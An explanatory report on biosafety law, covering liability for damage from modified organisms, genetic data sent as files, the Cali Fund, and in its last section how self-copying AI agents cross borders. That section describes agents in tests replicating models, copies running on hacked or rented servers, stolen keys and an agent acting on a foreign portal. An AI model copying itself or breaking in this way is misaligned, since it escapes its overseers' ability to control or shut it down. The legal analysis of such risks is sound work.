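The negotiators never agreed on whether the rules cover processed materials made from modified organisms, such as flour and oil. They proposed a statement for the meeting's report, which the Convention on Biological Diversity reproduces, acknowledging that Parties understood Article 27 differently on this point. On one view, a country may apply the rules to damage from such materials if it can trace the damage to the living modified organism they came from.

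### What counts as damage

The United Nations' *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2010) defines damage as an adverse effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, taking risks to human health into account. The effect must be significant and "measurable or otherwise observable".

The authority should judge whether an effect is measurable against a scientific baseline, where one exists, allowing for natural variation and other human causes. Suppose survey nets in a lake used to catch 1,000 native fish a year and now catch 700. If the catch had ranged from 650 to 1,100 over the previous decade, the fall would be weak evidence of damage. If it had never dropped below 950, the authority would have a case. A country that has never surveyed the lake can rely on "otherwise observable" effects, but they will be harder to defend if the company appeals.

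Four factors help to decide whether an effect is significant:

- whether the change is long-term or permanent, meaning that nature will not reverse it within a reasonable time;
- how large the change is, in quantity or in kind;
- whether it reduces the goods and services that biodiversity provides, such as fish to catch;
- the extent of any adverse effects on human health.

The treaty sets no numerical thresholds for damage. An allergic reaction to modified maize would not by itself count as damage, because the treaty considers human health only alongside biodiversity. The farmers' losses over StarLink maize and LL601 rice would not count either.

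Article 4 also requires a causal link between the LMO and the damage, but leaves the test to domestic law. One country may require proof on the balance of probabilities, while another asks the company to disprove the link. A laboratory can often identify which modified organism is present, but that doesn't establish why a native fish species declined. If overfishing and pollution also harmed the fish, domestic law determines whether a partial cause is enough and how to divide the cost.

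### Who has to act

The duty to respond falls on the "operator", meaning "any person in direct or indirect control of the living modified organism". Each country determines in its own law who that includes. The treaty lists the permit holder, the person who put the organism on the market, the developer, producer, notifier, exporter, importer, carrier and supplier. These are only examples, so a country could add the farmer who grows a modified crop.

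The choice matters because these people have very different amounts of money and may live in different countries. If a law names only the importer, a small trading firm could end up paying for damage done by a multinational's product, while a law that names only the developer might leave local officials with a rich defendant they cannot reach. If the law names several people, the authority can choose among them, and an operator that pays can still claim against anyone else who owes it money, such as a supplier that sent the wrong strain.

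In practice, most Parties have not narrowed down who can be held responsible. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2022), a progress note by the Secretariat, found that 31 of the 36 Parties with relevant laws defined the operator. Similar shares of those Parties chose each role on the treaty's list.

When damage occurs, the operator must immediately inform the competent authority, evaluate the damage and take appropriate response measures. The authority must identify which operator caused the damage, evaluate the damage itself and decide what the operator should do. It may take the measures itself, particularly if the operator fails to, and recover its costs from the operator. The operator must be able to challenge the authority's decision, but a challenge does not stop the authority from acting unless domestic law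 provides otherwise.

These duties apply whether or not the operator was careless. An operator that followed every condition of its permit still has to respond if its organism causes damage, unless domestic law exempts it.

The authority also does not have to wait for harm. If the available information indicates a "sufficient likelihood" of damage without timely action, the operator must act to avoid it. The treaty does not define that threshold. In the 2022 note, 35 of the 44 reporting Parties said their laws covered this situation.

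Response measures can prevent, contain or reduce damage, or restore what it destroyed. To restore biodiversity, the operator should first return it to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. The operator may replace the loss with something else, possibly in another place, only if the authority finds such a return impossible. For instance, if modified fish had bred with the wild population throughout a lake, the authority might accept the protection of a similar population in a neighbouring lake. Critics could fairly object that the first lake has still lost something irreplaceable.

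### Which movements the rules cover

The rules apply to damage from LMOs that originated in a transboundary movement, whether they were intended for food, release into the environment or contained use. For intentional movements, the rules cover damage from any authorised use. They also cover damage from unintentional and illegal movements.

Several kinds of damage therefore fall outside them:

- **Organisms that never crossed a border.** If a university develops a modified beetle and releases it at home, any damage there is a matter for domestic law.
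- **Earlier movements.** The movement must have started after the Supplementary Protocol entered into force for the Party that received the organism. Burkina Faso has been a Party since March 2018, but the eggs of the mosquitoes that Target Malaria released in Bana in 2019 had arrived in 2016, so these rules would not have applied to damage from that release.
- **The high seas.** Damage must occur within the limits of a Party's national jurisdiction.
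- **Unauthorised uses of lawful imports.** If a country admits modified maize as animal feed and farmers plant it, the movement was legal and intentional but the planting was not authorised. A literal reading leaves out any damage from it, although the evidence from Oaxaca suggests that farmers do sow imported grain. The authority could argue that the damage resulted from distributing the grain, which was authorised.

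The treaty's main scope provisions do not cover movements from non-Parties, such as American maize arriving in Mexico, but Article 3(7) requires a Party's implementing law to apply to damage from them too. Mexico must therefore be able to order a response from the importer, or from an American company with assets in Mexico. The United States, as a non-Party, has no duty to help Mexico collect.

### What each state decides for itself

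The Supplementary Protocol requires every Party to provide for response measures but leaves most of the terms open:

| Subject | What a Party may do |
|---|---|
| Exemptions | Excuse operators after acts of God, war or civil unrest, and add any other exemption it thinks fit |
| Time limits | Set a deadline for action against an operator and decide when the clock starts |
| Financial limits | Cap the costs that the authority can recover |
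| Financial security | Require insurance or other proof that the operator can pay |
| Injury, lost property and lost income | Keep its existing civil law, write special rules, or combine the two |

The treaty's text sets no limit on the exemptions a country can add. A country could excuse every operator that complied with its permit, which would leave taxpayers to pay for most accidents involving approved organisms. A court might hold that such broad exemptions defeat the treaty's purpose.

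The provision on civil liability requires little. Parties must aim to have adequate rules on the material or personal damage that accompanies damage to biodiversity, but they can comply by continuing to apply their existing general law. A party that writes new rules must address, "as appropriate", the definition of damage, the standard of liability, who is liable and who may bring a claim. It may require victims to prove fault, or choose strict liability, under which they need not.

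This flexibility allowed countries with very different courts to agree. But a company faces different risks in each country, and a victim's chance of compensation depends on where the harm occurs.

### From an escape to a repair bill

The following case is invented. A Ugandan company imports eggs of a fast-growing modified tilapia from a British supplier and keeps the fish in a closed hatchery near Lake Albert, which Uganda shares with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All three countries are Parties to the Supplementary Protocol. A flood breaks the hatchery wall and several thousand fish reach the lake.

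The company must inform the Ugandan authority at once. Nobody has yet seen any harm, but according to the hatchery's own data, the fish outcompete a native species for food. The authority decides that damage is sufficiently likely and orders the company to net the escaped fish. The company nets for a month and stops when its money runs short, and the authority takes over.

Two years later, native fish numbers are far below any recorded in ten years of surveys, and biologists expect no natural recovery. The authority concludes that the effect is measurable and significant, and that the tilapia caused it. It then pays for a programme to breed and restock the native species.

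| Work | Cost in dollars | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|
| First month of netting | 250,000 | Company |
| Surveys and evaluation | 80,000 | Authority |
| Further netting | 150,000 | Authority |
| Breeding and restocking native fish | 320,000 | Authority |
| Total | 800,000 | |

The authority has spent 550,000 dollars and can claim it from the company. What it gets back depends on Ugandan law and on the company's finances:

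- If the law has no relevant exemption or cap and the company can pay, the authority recovers everything.
- If the law caps recovery at 400,000 dollars, the public pays the remaining 150,000.
- If the law treats the flood as an act of God, the public may have to pay all 550,000. A company that expected this outcome might never have cast a net.
- If the company has only 300,000 dollars left, the public pays at least 250,000, whatever the law provides.

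The company may have a claim against the builder of the wall. This bill does not include the 200,000 dollars in income that local fishers lost, and they would have to sue for it under Ugandan civil law.

Some of the tilapia also swim to the Congolese shore. The movement is unintentional, so the rules cover the damage there, and the Congolese authority must identify the operator, a company in another country. The authority can restore its own waters and bill the company. But the Supplementary Protocol has no rules on which country's courts hear a dispute and does not require Uganda to collect the debt. An imported organism usually has an importer the authority can reach, but an organism that swims across does not.

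The Congolese government could also claim against Uganda itself. The treaty does not change the general law of state responsibility, so besides the damage, the Congo would have to show that Uganda had breached an international duty, for example by failing to supervise the hatchery.

### Why insurance is hard to find

An operator's duty to pay is worth little if the operator is bankrupt. During the negotiations some countries wanted compulsory insurance or another form of financial security, while others feared that it would restrict trade. Article 10 lets a Party require financial security if doing so is consistent with the Party's other international obligations. The article also required a study of financial security.

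The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on Financial Security Mechanisms* (2021), by the legal scholar Michael Faure, found insurers very reluctant to cover damage to biodiversity from living modified organisms. To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and these data barely exist. Property insurance does not work either, because nobody owns biodiversity.

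Faure examined three main alternatives. A company can insure itself by keeping enough assets to meet a claim. This is cheap and gives it a strong reason to be careful, but the money may disappear if the company fails, so someone has to check its accounts. Small firms usually can't insure themselves this way. Operators can also form a pool and share losses after an accident. They don't need to predict the odds beforehand, and they have a reason to watch one another, but their risks must be similar. A compensation fund can pay even when no one can identify who caused the damage, but if general taxes finance it, it gives operators no added reason to take care.

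These findings make compulsory insurance difficult, because a law that requires coverage no insurer sells effectively bans the organism. Supporters could reply that the public should not have to bear a risk without compensation when insurers refuse it, but insurers also refuse risks that are merely unfamiliar.

According to the 2022 progress note, 13 Parties said they had financial security measures. Ten required evidence of a secure source of money, six had compulsory insurance and five had government schemes such as funds. Some used more than one. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2024), the Parties regretted that only a few governments had sent details of their measures.

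### The seed companies' own scheme

While governments were negotiating, six large seed and chemical companies drew up a private alternative called the Compact. They were BASF, Bayer, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta, which mergers have since reduced to four. Each member promises by contract to respond if an LMO it has released damages biodiversity. A state can bring a claim, which can go to binding arbitration if the company disputes it. Members must show that they have the money to meet their commitments, so Faure's study discusses the Compact in its chapter on self-insurance.

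| | Supplementary Protocol | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Each Party's domestic law | A contract among companies |
| Whose organisms | Those of any operator, if a border crossing lies behind them | Only those of members |
| Who starts the process | The country's own authority, by giving an order | A state, by making a claim |
| Who settles a dispute | Domestic courts or officials | Arbitrators |
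| Proof that the company can pay | Only if domestic law requires it | A condition of membership |
| Lost income and injury | Left to domestic civil law | Outside the scheme |

The Compact has two advantages for a poor country. The companies it covers can pay, and arbitration avoids having to sue a foreign company in its home courts. A state might be able to use the Compact even if it has not joined the Supplementary Protocol.

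However, the companies wrote the Compact's terms, including the definition of damage and the defences, and a state that makes a claim accepts them. The state must also prove its case to arbitrators before it can compel any repair, whereas an authority under the Supplementary Protocol can order action before any dispute is settled. The hypothetical Ugandan hatchery would not be a member, and a university laboratory or a non-profit project that releases mosquitoes probably would not be either. No claim under the Compact appears to have become public, so nobody knows how generously arbitrators would interpret it.

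### Who has joined

The Supplementary Protocol entered into force on 5 March 2018, after Japan in December 2017 supplied the last of the 40 state ratifications it needed. By March 2026 it had 55 Parties (54 states and the EU), slightly under a third of the Cartagena Protocol's membership. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* includes Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and most EU states. India is the only one of the five largest growers of modified crops to have joined. Brazil signed in 2012 but has not ratified, and Argentina, Canada and the United States cannot join unless they first become Parties to the Cartagena Protocol.

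Membership has grown slowly. The 2022 progress note counted 49 Parties and reported that 37 other countries had a national process under way to join, but only six countries joined in the following four years. Some governments may see little reason to hurry, because a country can pass the same liability law without ratifying. Ratification would oblige it to keep that law, but would not give it the right to make another Party recover the costs of damage.

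Among those that have joined, implementation is uneven. Of the 44 that had reported by January 2022, 27 said their measures were fully in place, seven reported partial measures, five only drafts and five none. Thirty-eight had identified an authority to deal with damage, but only three Parties had posted its contact details on the Biosafety Clearing-House, where a foreign operator would look for them.

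### Whether anyone has used the rules

No country appears to have published a case in which its authority ordered response measures, or recovered their cost, under the Supplementary Protocol. The closest evidence of use comes from nine Parties that told the Secretariat their courts had recognised civil liability for damage from LMOs. The Secretariat's summary gives no details of the rulings, which may have concerned losses such as a farmer's contaminated harvest and relied on ordinary law rather than the Supplementary Protocol.

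Official monitoring would probably not reveal a case if there were one. The treaty required a review of its effectiveness in 2023, five years after it entered into force. The Parties decided to combine that review with the Cartagena Protocol's fifth review in 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2026). The Biosafety Clearing-House lists three indicators for the treaty's review: the share of Cartagena Parties that have joined the treaty, the share of members with the necessary measures, and the share that report. None of them measures incidents, orders or money recovered. Delegates in Nairobi adopted a recommendation on the combined review in August 2026 and sent it to the Meeting of the Parties in Yerevan, according to the Convention's *Draft report of the meeting* (2026).

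The lack of cases may mean, as with emergency notices, that there was little damage to report or that governments missed it. Many organisms now in use also crossed a border before the rules applied. The clearest example of a modified animal living wild is the fluorescent zebrafish in Brazilian streams, and Brazil never ratified the rules.

A liability rule can also encourage care even if nobody makes a claim under it. The Convention on Biological Diversity Secretariat's fact sheet, *The Nagoya—Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress*, argues that the prospect of paying for damage gives operators an incentive to handle organisms safely. That is plausible for a company with assets in a country that enforces its law. But the LL601 settlement, which came from American courts applying American law, had already given seed companies a strong reason to be careful, and nobody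 has measured whether the Supplementary Protocol added to it.

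## What happens when genes cross a border as data?

The consent procedure and the liability rules both depend on a living modified organism (LMO) moving between countries. A company can instead send the organism's genetic sequence as a computer file, and a laboratory in the receiving country can build the organism from it. That country then has a new LMO that never crossed its border.

Such files, which diplomats call digital sequence information, also weaken the Nagoya Protocol, a separate treaty that lets countries claim a share of the profits from their plants, animals and microbes. Governments have agreed on a voluntary levy for sequences in place of permits, and it has so far raised about ten thousand dollars.

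### From a file to an organism

A sequence file is a string of letters, each standing for one unit of DNA. A commercial supplier chemically synthesizes short pieces of DNA from the file and joins them into longer ones. The laboratory then puts the DNA into a living cell it already keeps, such as a yeast cell. To make a virus, it puts the DNA into cells that produce the virus. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered from a company.

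According to *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, manufacturers produced ten million doses of a vaccine within a month of receiving the viral strain's sequence by email. A researcher with a hand-held sequencer can read a sample's DNA in less than a day, without taking the sample home.

Sending genes across a border as data works much better for some organisms than for others. To recreate modified maize, a laboratory would have to insert the DNA into plant cells, grow whole plants from them, select the few that work and breed the trait into local varieties. That takes years, and anyone trying to evade the rules would find it easier to smuggle seed. For now, the gap in the Protocol's coverage of genetic data matters mainly for microbes and viruses.

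### Whether the Cartagena Protocol applies

Under Article 3 of the Cartagena Protocol, an LMO must be a living organism, so neither a file nor DNA in a test tube qualifies. The Protocol's import rules do not apply even if the laboratory orders its DNA from a foreign supplier and physical material crosses the border.

Expert groups under the Convention on Biological Diversity have mostly considered the organisms that come out of the laboratory. The Convention's *Report of the ad hoc technical expert group on synthetic biology* recalls that in 2016 governments took note of the experts' conclusion that living organisms developed through synthetic biology are similar to LMOs. Governments also noted that existing risk assessment methods are a good basis for assessing these organisms. An organism built from a file would therefore normally count as an LMO as soon as it exists, but that does not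 make emailing the file an import.

The experts' 2019 agenda also included organisms that may fall outside the definition of an LMO (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2019). An exact copy of a natural virus is a plausible example. It has no novel combination of genetic material, so it is probably not an LMO even if a laboratory synthesised its entire genome, yet it could be far more dangerous than any modified maize.

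EcoNexus, a research group critical of genetic engineering, argued that neither the Cartagena Protocol nor its liability rules sufficiently cover synthetic organisms or genetic parts. The experts' conclusion weakens the claim about synthetic organisms. EcoNexus is right about parts, since a gene that is not in an organism cannot be an LMO.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading on the ground that someone who avoids prior consent by emailing a sequence with building instructions defeats the Protocol's purpose. Interpreters must take a treaty's purpose into account, but they can hardly stretch "living organism" to include a file. A country could use its freedom under Article 2 to require a permit for such files. Governments could also amend the definition, but they have shown little interest in doing so. Keiper and Atanassova, who both work for the chemical company BASF, noted in *Regulation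 of Synthetic Biology* (2020) that governments were discussing sequence data under both the Cartagena and Nagoya Protocols. The decisions that followed were about sharing money.

### Which domestic rules still catch the organism

*Regulatory Status of Genome-Edited Organisms Under the Japanese Cartagena Act* explains that Article 8(g) of the Convention requires its parties to control the risks of using and releasing LMOs. This duty applies whether or not an LMO crosses a border. It also binds Argentina, Australia and Canada, although they have not joined the Cartagena Protocol.

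Eswatini, for example, passed a Biosafety Act in 2012. According to *Regulatory framework for genetically modified organisms in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, the Act covers the use, transfer and handling of LMOs inside the country, and the Eswatini Environment Authority applies it. Suppose a British company wants a laboratory there to release a modified bacterium that cleans up oil, and that both countries are Parties to all the biosafety treaties. The company could ship the bacterium or email its DNA sequence.

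| Rule | Company ships the bacterium | Company emails the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent to the import | Applies | Does not apply |
| Exporter's duty to disclose risks and earlier refusals | Applies | Does not apply |
| Shipping documents | Required | None exist |
| Eswatini's own law on use and release | Applies | Applies once the laboratory makes the bacterium |
| Duty to warn neighbours of a dangerous escape | Applies | Applies |
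| Liability rules of the Supplementary Protocol | Apply | Apply only to damage in another country that the bacterium reaches |

Eswatini can refuse the release whether the organism is shipped in or made locally from genetic data, and its officials can ask the laboratory for the same risk assessment. But when only data crosses the border, they don't get the notification that would have told them about the project before a shipped organism arrived. They depend on the laboratory to apply for a permit, and if it doesn't, they can't catch the omission at a port.

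Countries without biosafety laws lose the most. When an exporter ships seed to one of them, the Protocol at least does not treat an unanswered notification as consent. No such default protects them from an organism built inside the country.

### How the Nagoya Protocol ties payment to material

Under the Cartagena Protocol, the country receiving a modified organism gives consent, whereas under the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, the country providing the genetic material does. The Nagoya Protocol entered into force on 12 October 2014 and had 141 Parties ten years later, according to the *Summary of the 2024 UN Biodiversity Conference* (Tsioumani, Hovden and colleagues, 2024).

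Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a plant from Peru:

1. It asks the Peruvian authority for consent before it collects the plant, and the authority may refuse.
2. The two sides agree on terms, which might include a royalty, joint research or training for Peruvian scientists.
3. Peru issues a permit, which the company can show as proof that it obtained the plant lawfully.
4. France must take measures to ensure that companies on its territory use only material that they obtained with consent.

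The arrangement depends on someone needing the physical plant. If a university sequences it and uploads the result to a public database, a second company in Japan can download the useful gene without asking Peru, signing anything or paying. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) notes that a country can lose its claim to a share this way, unless its agreement with the collector covers sequences or the database records the sample's origin.

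The three main databases of genetic sequences, in the United States, Europe and Japan, share their contents and have 34 million downloads a year. Only 16 per cent of their sequences include the country of origin, according to a 2024 study for the Convention.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Japanese company owes Peru anything. *Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation* traces the problem to the Convention's definition of genetic resources as genetic "material", which is awkward to apply to something intangible. Some industrialised countries conclude that sequence data fall outside the treaties. Many provider countries answer that the Nagoya Protocol covers research on a resource's genetic composition, and later applications and sales, and that reading a sequence is such research. Their argument is strong against the university, which handled the plant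 and agreed to terms, but weaker against the company, which did neither.

The Convention's experts on synthetic biology were the first to put this problem on its agenda. Third World Network summarises the problem as "access without benefit-sharing".

### The Cali Fund

In Montreal in December 2022, governments agreed that users of sequence data should share the benefits through a common system, including a global fund, rather than through separate deals with each country. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *15/9. Digital sequence information on genetic resources* recalls that the Convention and the Nagoya Protocol are the legal framework for benefit-sharing. But it leaves the dispute over "material" unresolved and, as the lawyers' blog Völkerrechtsblog points out, does not define digital sequence information.

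The terms came two years later in Cali, Colombia, in decision 16/2, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. It asks for money from companies in sectors that benefit directly or indirectly from sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. According to Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*, a company should contribute if its average over three years exceeds at least two of these thresholds:

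- total assets of 20 million dollars;
- sales of 50 million dollars;
- profit of 5 million dollars.

The suggested contribution is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. The two are equal when profit is 10 per cent of revenue. A seed company with revenue of 200 million dollars and profit of 10 million would pay 100,000 dollars based on profit or 200,000 based on revenue. A drug company with revenue of 50 billion and profit of 10 billion would pay 100 million based on profit or 50 million based on revenue. A company free to choose would presumably pay the lower amount.

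That choice could halve the fund's income from its richest contributors. Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026), which draws on a Guardian investigation, cites an estimate by the research group Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies could have contributed about 756 million dollars for 2025. The estimate probably uses revenue, because 1 per cent of their combined profit of about 161 billion dollars would have been about 1.6 billion.

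At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, directly or through their governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*. The rest is for biodiversity work in developing countries.

Payment is voluntary, and the decision only invites governments to encourage companies in their territory to contribute. Pakhi Das of the conservation group Plant-for-the-Planet told The Straits Times in October 2026 that no country had passed a law to do so or was discussing one (*Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*).

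### What the fund has raised

The fund's designers hoped for about a billion dollars a year. A June 2026 London School of Economics study, reported by Asianet Newsable, identified 21,690 possible contributors in 100 countries. If all of them paid at the suggested rates, the fund would raise about 3.65 billion dollars a year. Another estimate, which allows for uneven participation and different levels of use, is 929 million dollars.

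When the Yerevan conference opened in October 2026, companies had pledged 10,656 dollars and paid 7,085. The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI had paid 5,000 and 1,000 dollars, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM had paid 1,085. By 10 November, five small companies had paid a total of 10,588 dollars, about 0.001 percent of the billion-dollar annual target. No major drug, agricultural or biotechnology company had paid.

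El Espectador's *COP17* reports that Astrid Schomaker, the Convention's executive secretary, called the sum disappointing but unsurprising, since companies still had to learn to trust a new instrument. Companies do need time, but that doesn't explain why none of the largest had made even a token payment after 21 months.

In Cali, governments had commissioned studies of company size and contribution rates to help them settle more of the rules in Yerevan, as they were supposed to do. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, the Yerevan meeting reaffirmed the rates of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. But it put off most other questions until the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028, including which companies should pay, how to hold databases accountable for their role and how to distribute the money. Das told Geo News (2026) that by delaying, governments "have all but ensured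 the fund remains empty until then".

### Whether a levy can replace permission

The argument for a levy starts with the problem that permits fail in practice. A country can stop a traveller carrying a plant, but it cannot stop people from copying a sequence that is online. A breeder who searches sequences from 60 countries might need 60 agreements, if the countries could be identified at all. By contrast, an official can collect a levy using only the company's accounts. A levy also lets researchers keep using the databases freely, which matters a great deal for tracking epidemics and designing vaccines.

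Under a levy, provider countries get money but give up the right to refuse. A community that objects to anyone patenting a cream made from its medicinal plant can withhold consent under the Nagoya Protocol, but it has no say over what database users do. It can still refuse the original sample or forbid the collector to upload the sequence, though many such bans would leave scientists with poorer data. The loss of control is more serious for biosafety, because payment can make up for a missed share of profits, but a country still gets no warning that someone is about to release an organism built from a file.

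Provider countries and their allies also doubt that the money will come or reach the right people. Third World Network's *Digital Sequence Information Draft Decision Reveals Gaps & Uncertainties* (2024) called the draft Cali decision unfit for fair benefit-sharing. Missing records of origin could skew payments against the countries with the most species. In Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*, An Lambrechts of Greenpeace International accused large corporations of fighting first to keep the fund voluntary and then to stop it from working.

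The main reason for choosing a levy was to avoid tracing which products use digital sequence data. Guilherme Cintra of the drug industry's international federation objects that a charge on a company's whole revenue may be disproportionate, because not every medicine relies on such data. His objection is fair for companies that use little of it, but charging only for the products that use it would require that tracing.

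Companies also fear paying twice, since Brazil, India and South Africa have their own access laws. They want a certificate from the fund to satisfy those laws too. A group of countries including Britain, Chile and Germany supports the idea under the slogan "pay once, comply everywhere". But Siva Thambisetty of the London School of Economics says companies can obtain the same data by many routes, which makes it hard to certify how they accessed every sequence.

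The simplest explanation for the empty fund, from Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI, is that a company has little reason to contribute while its competitors do not. Compulsory national levies would remove that problem. They would also give provider countries more reason to accept the fund's certificate in place of their own charges, but companies want that acceptance before they pay. Until governments settle this, a company that pays into the fund may still owe money under Indian or Brazilian law, and the fund does not penalize companies that ignore it.

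## When does a self-copying AI system cross a border?

A gene sequence sent as a file does nothing until a laboratory builds an organism from it, and the receiving country can at least regulate the laboratory. A trained AI model is already a file and needs only a suitable computer to run. Whether it has entered a country depends on which part of it has moved and what that part does there.

### What there is to copy

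The largest part of an AI system is usually the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are about 119 gigabytes and would take about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. One program loads the weights onto graphics processors and answers requests. A second program, called a harness, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The harness lets the model act as well as write, and the two together are called an agent. The agent also needs instructions and credentials, such as passwords and the keys to paid services.

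Running the weights produces an instance, which works from the text it has read and written so far. One file of weights can serve thousands of instances. If an agent copied only its weights to another machine, the new instance would have the same abilities but would not continue the old one's task unless the agent also copied its instructions and notes.

These parts can be in different countries. Suppose an American company keeps a model on servers in Virginia. Four events might count as a crossing into Germany.

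| Event | Where the weights are | Where the model runs | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored abroad | Virginia and Germany | Virginia | A file |
| A copy running abroad | Virginia and Germany | Virginia and Germany | A file, or only instructions to fetch one |
| A user abroad reaching a model at home | Virginia | Virginia | The user's requests and the model's answers |
| An agent at home acting on a computer abroad | Virginia | Virginia | The agent's commands |

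A state can usually apply its law to events on its territory and to its own citizens and companies. Many states also claim authority over acts abroad that have substantial effects at home. Germany and the United States could therefore both claim jurisdiction over any of the four.

### Weights stored abroad

If the weights are stored on a disk in Frankfurt, a German court can order the data centre to delete them. The United States has authority over the company, and its export controls still apply to a controlled item after it leaves the country.

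In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, published in the Federal Register, on the weights of certain advanced AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers keep the weights private. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for firms in close allied countries.

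The AI Diffusion Rule, the first export rule written for model weights, had a compliance date of 15 May 2025 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Two days earlier, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*), so it never had any practical effect. BIS promised a replacement, but no new American control on weights appears to have followed.

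The rule would have had gaps anyway. It left out published weights, which anyone can download. American export rules also generally do not count technology as exported if it is encrypted end to end, unless the sender deliberately stores it in certain countries. If that applied to weights, an encrypted file in Frankfurt might not count as an export until somebody received the key. A company whose model had sent out its own weights could argue that it had exported nothing. The company might still lose, because BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

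Data-transfer law applies only if the file contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from the weights, sending the weights out of the EU could count as a transfer under the EU's existing limits. But those limits assume that one organisation discloses data to another. A model that copied itself to a hacked server abroad would look more like a data breach, which a company must normally report to its regulator within 72 hours.

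Even a well-drafted rule would be hard to enforce after the first copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that if weights had reached only a limited group, authorities might manage to stop them spreading, but verifying that nobody had made further copies would be "extremely difficult".

### A copy running abroad

When processors in Germany load the weights, Germany has the strongest claim to jurisdiction, because the machine and its owner are there. The United States can punish the American company or order it to help, but neither can switch off the German machine from home. Deleting the original in Virginia would not affect the copy.

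Export law covers the movement of a model's file and has no separate rule for the later moment when a copy starts running. Sometimes the file doesn't come from where the original model is. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested agents told to copy a model onto another machine. Some agents downloaded the same published weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of sending the weights across. A copy in Germany could therefore consist of weights from a public server in one country and a page of instructions from another.

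The EU's AI Act puts duties on whoever places an AI system on the European market or puts it into service there, even if they are based in the United States. If a copy installs itself on a hacked German server, arguably nobody has done either. German criminal law would cover the break-in, but there might be no break-in if the copy rented and paid for a server.

### A user abroad reaching a model at home

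When someone in Germany types a question into a chatbot that runs in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. The EU still claims authority over services offered to people in its territory. Under the AI Act, a developer can place a general-purpose model on the European market through online access alone, and the duties on developers of such models have applied since August 2025.

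US export law is much less clear. Senator Dave McCormick's office noted in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a statement for a bill he sponsored, that the main export statute does not explicitly address remote access. A foreign company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may therefore be able to rent time on one through a cloud service.

The bill would bring such access under export controls. The official summary, in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and that the Senate referred it to its banking committee. The bill had not advanced further by June 2026.

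The bill is mainly about chips. If it became law, the government could presumably require a licence before a foreign company trained a model on rented American processors. It is less clear whether a licence could cover queries to a finished model, because the weights are not currently controlled, although the chips that run them may be.

Data-transfer law already treats some remote access as a border crossing. The European Data Protection Board regards it as a transfer when an organisation outside the EU views personal data held inside it, even if no file moves. US Justice Department rules in force since April 2025 likewise restrict access from six countries, including China and Russia, to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. Lawmakers could take the same approach to AI models, but they would need a threshold to avoid regulating every chat with a user abroad.

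A self-copying system could also work this way, installing only its harness on a German machine and using a stolen key to keep calling the model in Virginia. That would be remote access, but it fits the bill's definition poorly because a program is not a "foreign person".

### An agent at home acting on a computer abroad

An agent can log into a German computer, or damage it, while its weights and all its running instances stay in Virginia. Germany can claim jurisdiction because the affected computer is there, and the United States can because the agent ran there. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force for about 80 states including Germany and the United States, requires each party to claim jurisdiction over computer crimes committed on its territory. According to the convention's official commentary, this includes attacks on computers in that territory by someone outside it.

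But the convention's offences require intent. If an agent breaks in against its developer's wishes, prosecutors may find that no person committed an offence. Export law is also of little help, because an agent's commands are not normally a controlled item.

An AI agent has probably already acted across a border. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists a June 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent, which probably ran in the United States, and an Australian statistics portal. The paper also lists 2026 incidents in tests of models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

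### How close systems are to copying themselves

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, outside a test, of a model copying its own weights to another country and running there. The evidence on whether a model could do this comes from laboratories.

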